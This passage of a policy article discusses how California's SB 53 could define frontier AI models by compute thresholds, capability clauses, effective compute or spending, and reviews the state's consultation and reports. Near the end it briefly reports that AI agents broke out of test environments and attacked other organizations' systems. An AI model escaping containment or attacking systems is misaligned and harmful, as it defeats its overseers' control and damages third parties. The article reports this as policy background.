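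A lower compute threshold would arguably follow the frontier better. The European threshold of 10^25 operations would cover GPT-5 if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro if its later training was large enough, but it would still miss Kimi K2.5.

#### A new equivalence clause

Restoring SB 1047's wording unchanged would conflict with the section's aim, because a capability threshold fixed at the 2024 level could cover models as far from the frontier as GPT-5.4 nano.

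The Department could instead propose to cover any model that performs within a stated margin of the best models released in the preceding year. The threshold would then rise as models improve, without a new vote, which is a considerable advantage because only the Legislature can change the law.

A capability bar that rises with rivals' progress would make planning harder than the 2024 clause did, because a developer would have to forecast that progress as well as its own score. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose 8.2 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that rate, the bar would rise about six points during a six-month training run. The state could freeze the comparison models and benchmarks every January, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to choose them.

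Outsiders could check such a test on a released model more easily than an operation count. They could not check it on a model that a company uses only internally, and SB 53 also addresses the risks of internal use.

A frontier-relative clause is also open to a safety objection, because it would stop covering new models with a dangerous capability once the leaders had moved well ahead. Mowshowitz had wanted SB 1047's clause to keep covering such models. Section 22757.14 is meant to cover the leaders, so the Department would have to go beyond that purpose to recommend covering a cheap and dangerous model well behind them. Arnold and Bernardo's second branch would have allowed this.

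#### Effective compute

Let C be the number of operations a developer uses and A the efficiency of its methods. Let C* and A* be the same quantities for the leading model. A frontier-relative test of effective compute covers the developer's model if

C × A ≥ s × C* × A*,

where s is the share of the leader's effective compute that counts as being at the frontier. If everyone's methods are equally good, A and A* cancel, leaving C ≥ s × C*. That is an ordinary operation count which rises with the largest training runs. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations as C* and a share of one-fifth, it comes to 10^26, the present threshold.

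Effective compute improves on an ordinary compute count only where methods differ, as they seem to have between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. To account for such differences, the state would need to know each company's own A, which companies have good reason to keep secret and outsiders cannot verify.

If the state published a single efficiency adjustment for everyone, the test would become an operation count that falls on a schedule, and that schedule would depend heavily on the estimated rate of efficiency gains. The Reason Foundation assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which would lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 2.1 × 10^25 after three years. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10^24. A new model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.5 would be covered under the second threshold but not the first. Both schedules would also tie the threshold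 to a constant level of performance, so the state would have to raise that level separately to keep up with the frontier.

#### Size or spending

SB 53 already uses revenue to identify well-resourced developers, and a company can look up last year's revenue before it starts training. But revenue makes little sense as a definition of a frontier model, for the reasons the Working Group gave against tests of company size.

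Spending on AI research is a better candidate, particularly for identifying developers at the frontier. A yearly spending test would have included the experiments behind GPT-5, which the operation count leaves out. Ball, who attacked SB 1047 in its first week, has drafted a federal statute that defines AI-related research and development spending. His definition includes staff, data and contracted services and excludes general corporate overhead. It relies on standard accounting rules, but someone would still have to decide which expenses are "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI.

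A private company does not have to publish accounts of its spending, so outsiders might find a spending test no easier to verify than a compute test. A laboratory that spends unusually little could also still fall outside it.

The operation count does best on the section's practical criteria alone, and the Department could defend keeping it at 10^26. But that would not meet the stated aim as long as models like Kimi K2.5 can equal Grok 4. The EU's combination is more promising. With a count of about 10^25, most developers would know early whether the definition covers them, and a public authority could add the few efficient models whose performance puts them at the frontier. The Legislature would have to accept some discretion by that authority, but it wouldn't need to pass a new law every time methods improve.

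### The consultation and the first report

The California Department of Technology invited comments through an online form, with a section for each of the three definitions and another for optional input. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organization, but the Department would review only comments received before June 1, 2026. It also planned information sessions on how to submit comments.

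The Department reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name. In mid-May, while the form was still open, its consultation page included no responses, so the public record doesn't show which companies or groups asked for what.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, criticizes the use of operation counts to classify models. Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, published suggestions addressed to the Department. He was mainly concerned with companies that build on other people's models. If the state counted all the compute behind a modified model, he wrote, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If the state didn't count it all, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

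SB 53 already avoids the first result because it counts only a developer's own compute, but this leaves the opposite gap that Curl saw. He proposed counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He also suggested counting a teacher model's compute toward the total for a model distilled from it.

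Both changes would track capability better than the present count but would do somewhat worse on the section's other criteria. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so a company that modified the model might not know whether it had crossed the threshold, and neither would the state. "Substantial AI development business" would also need a definition, perhaps one based on spending, like Ball's.

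No copy of the Department's first report had been found by December 2026. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the due date as January 1, 2027 and showed nothing filed as of August 7.

Another state report overtook the first review of SB 53's definitions. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety law in September. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 16. The Government Operations Agency produced it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report recommends state safety standards, tests by licensed independent organizations, and a power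 to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would not change the definition of a frontier model, but they would make it matter much more. A company that SB 53 wrongly covers today mostly has to publish documents and report incidents. Under the new proposals, major developers would have to meet state standards throughout a model's development, so they would need to know before training whether the law covered them, as under SB 1047.

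The licensed testers could make it easier to verify whether a model meets some of the definitions. With access to a company's models and records, they could check the operation count or compare a model's performance with that of rival models. But they would be working at companies the law already covers, so if a developer just below the threshold had a model that matched frontier models, no independent tester would be there to discover it.

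Legislators could introduce new bills from December 7, more than three weeks before the Department's report was due. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly to put the shutdown power and fuller incident reporting into law, so lawmakers may draft heavier duties before they receive advice on whom those duties should cover. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, so he will not be in the state Senate to sponsor the bills. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress. If Congress enacts one of his definitions, section 22757.14 will require the Department to align California's definition with it, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
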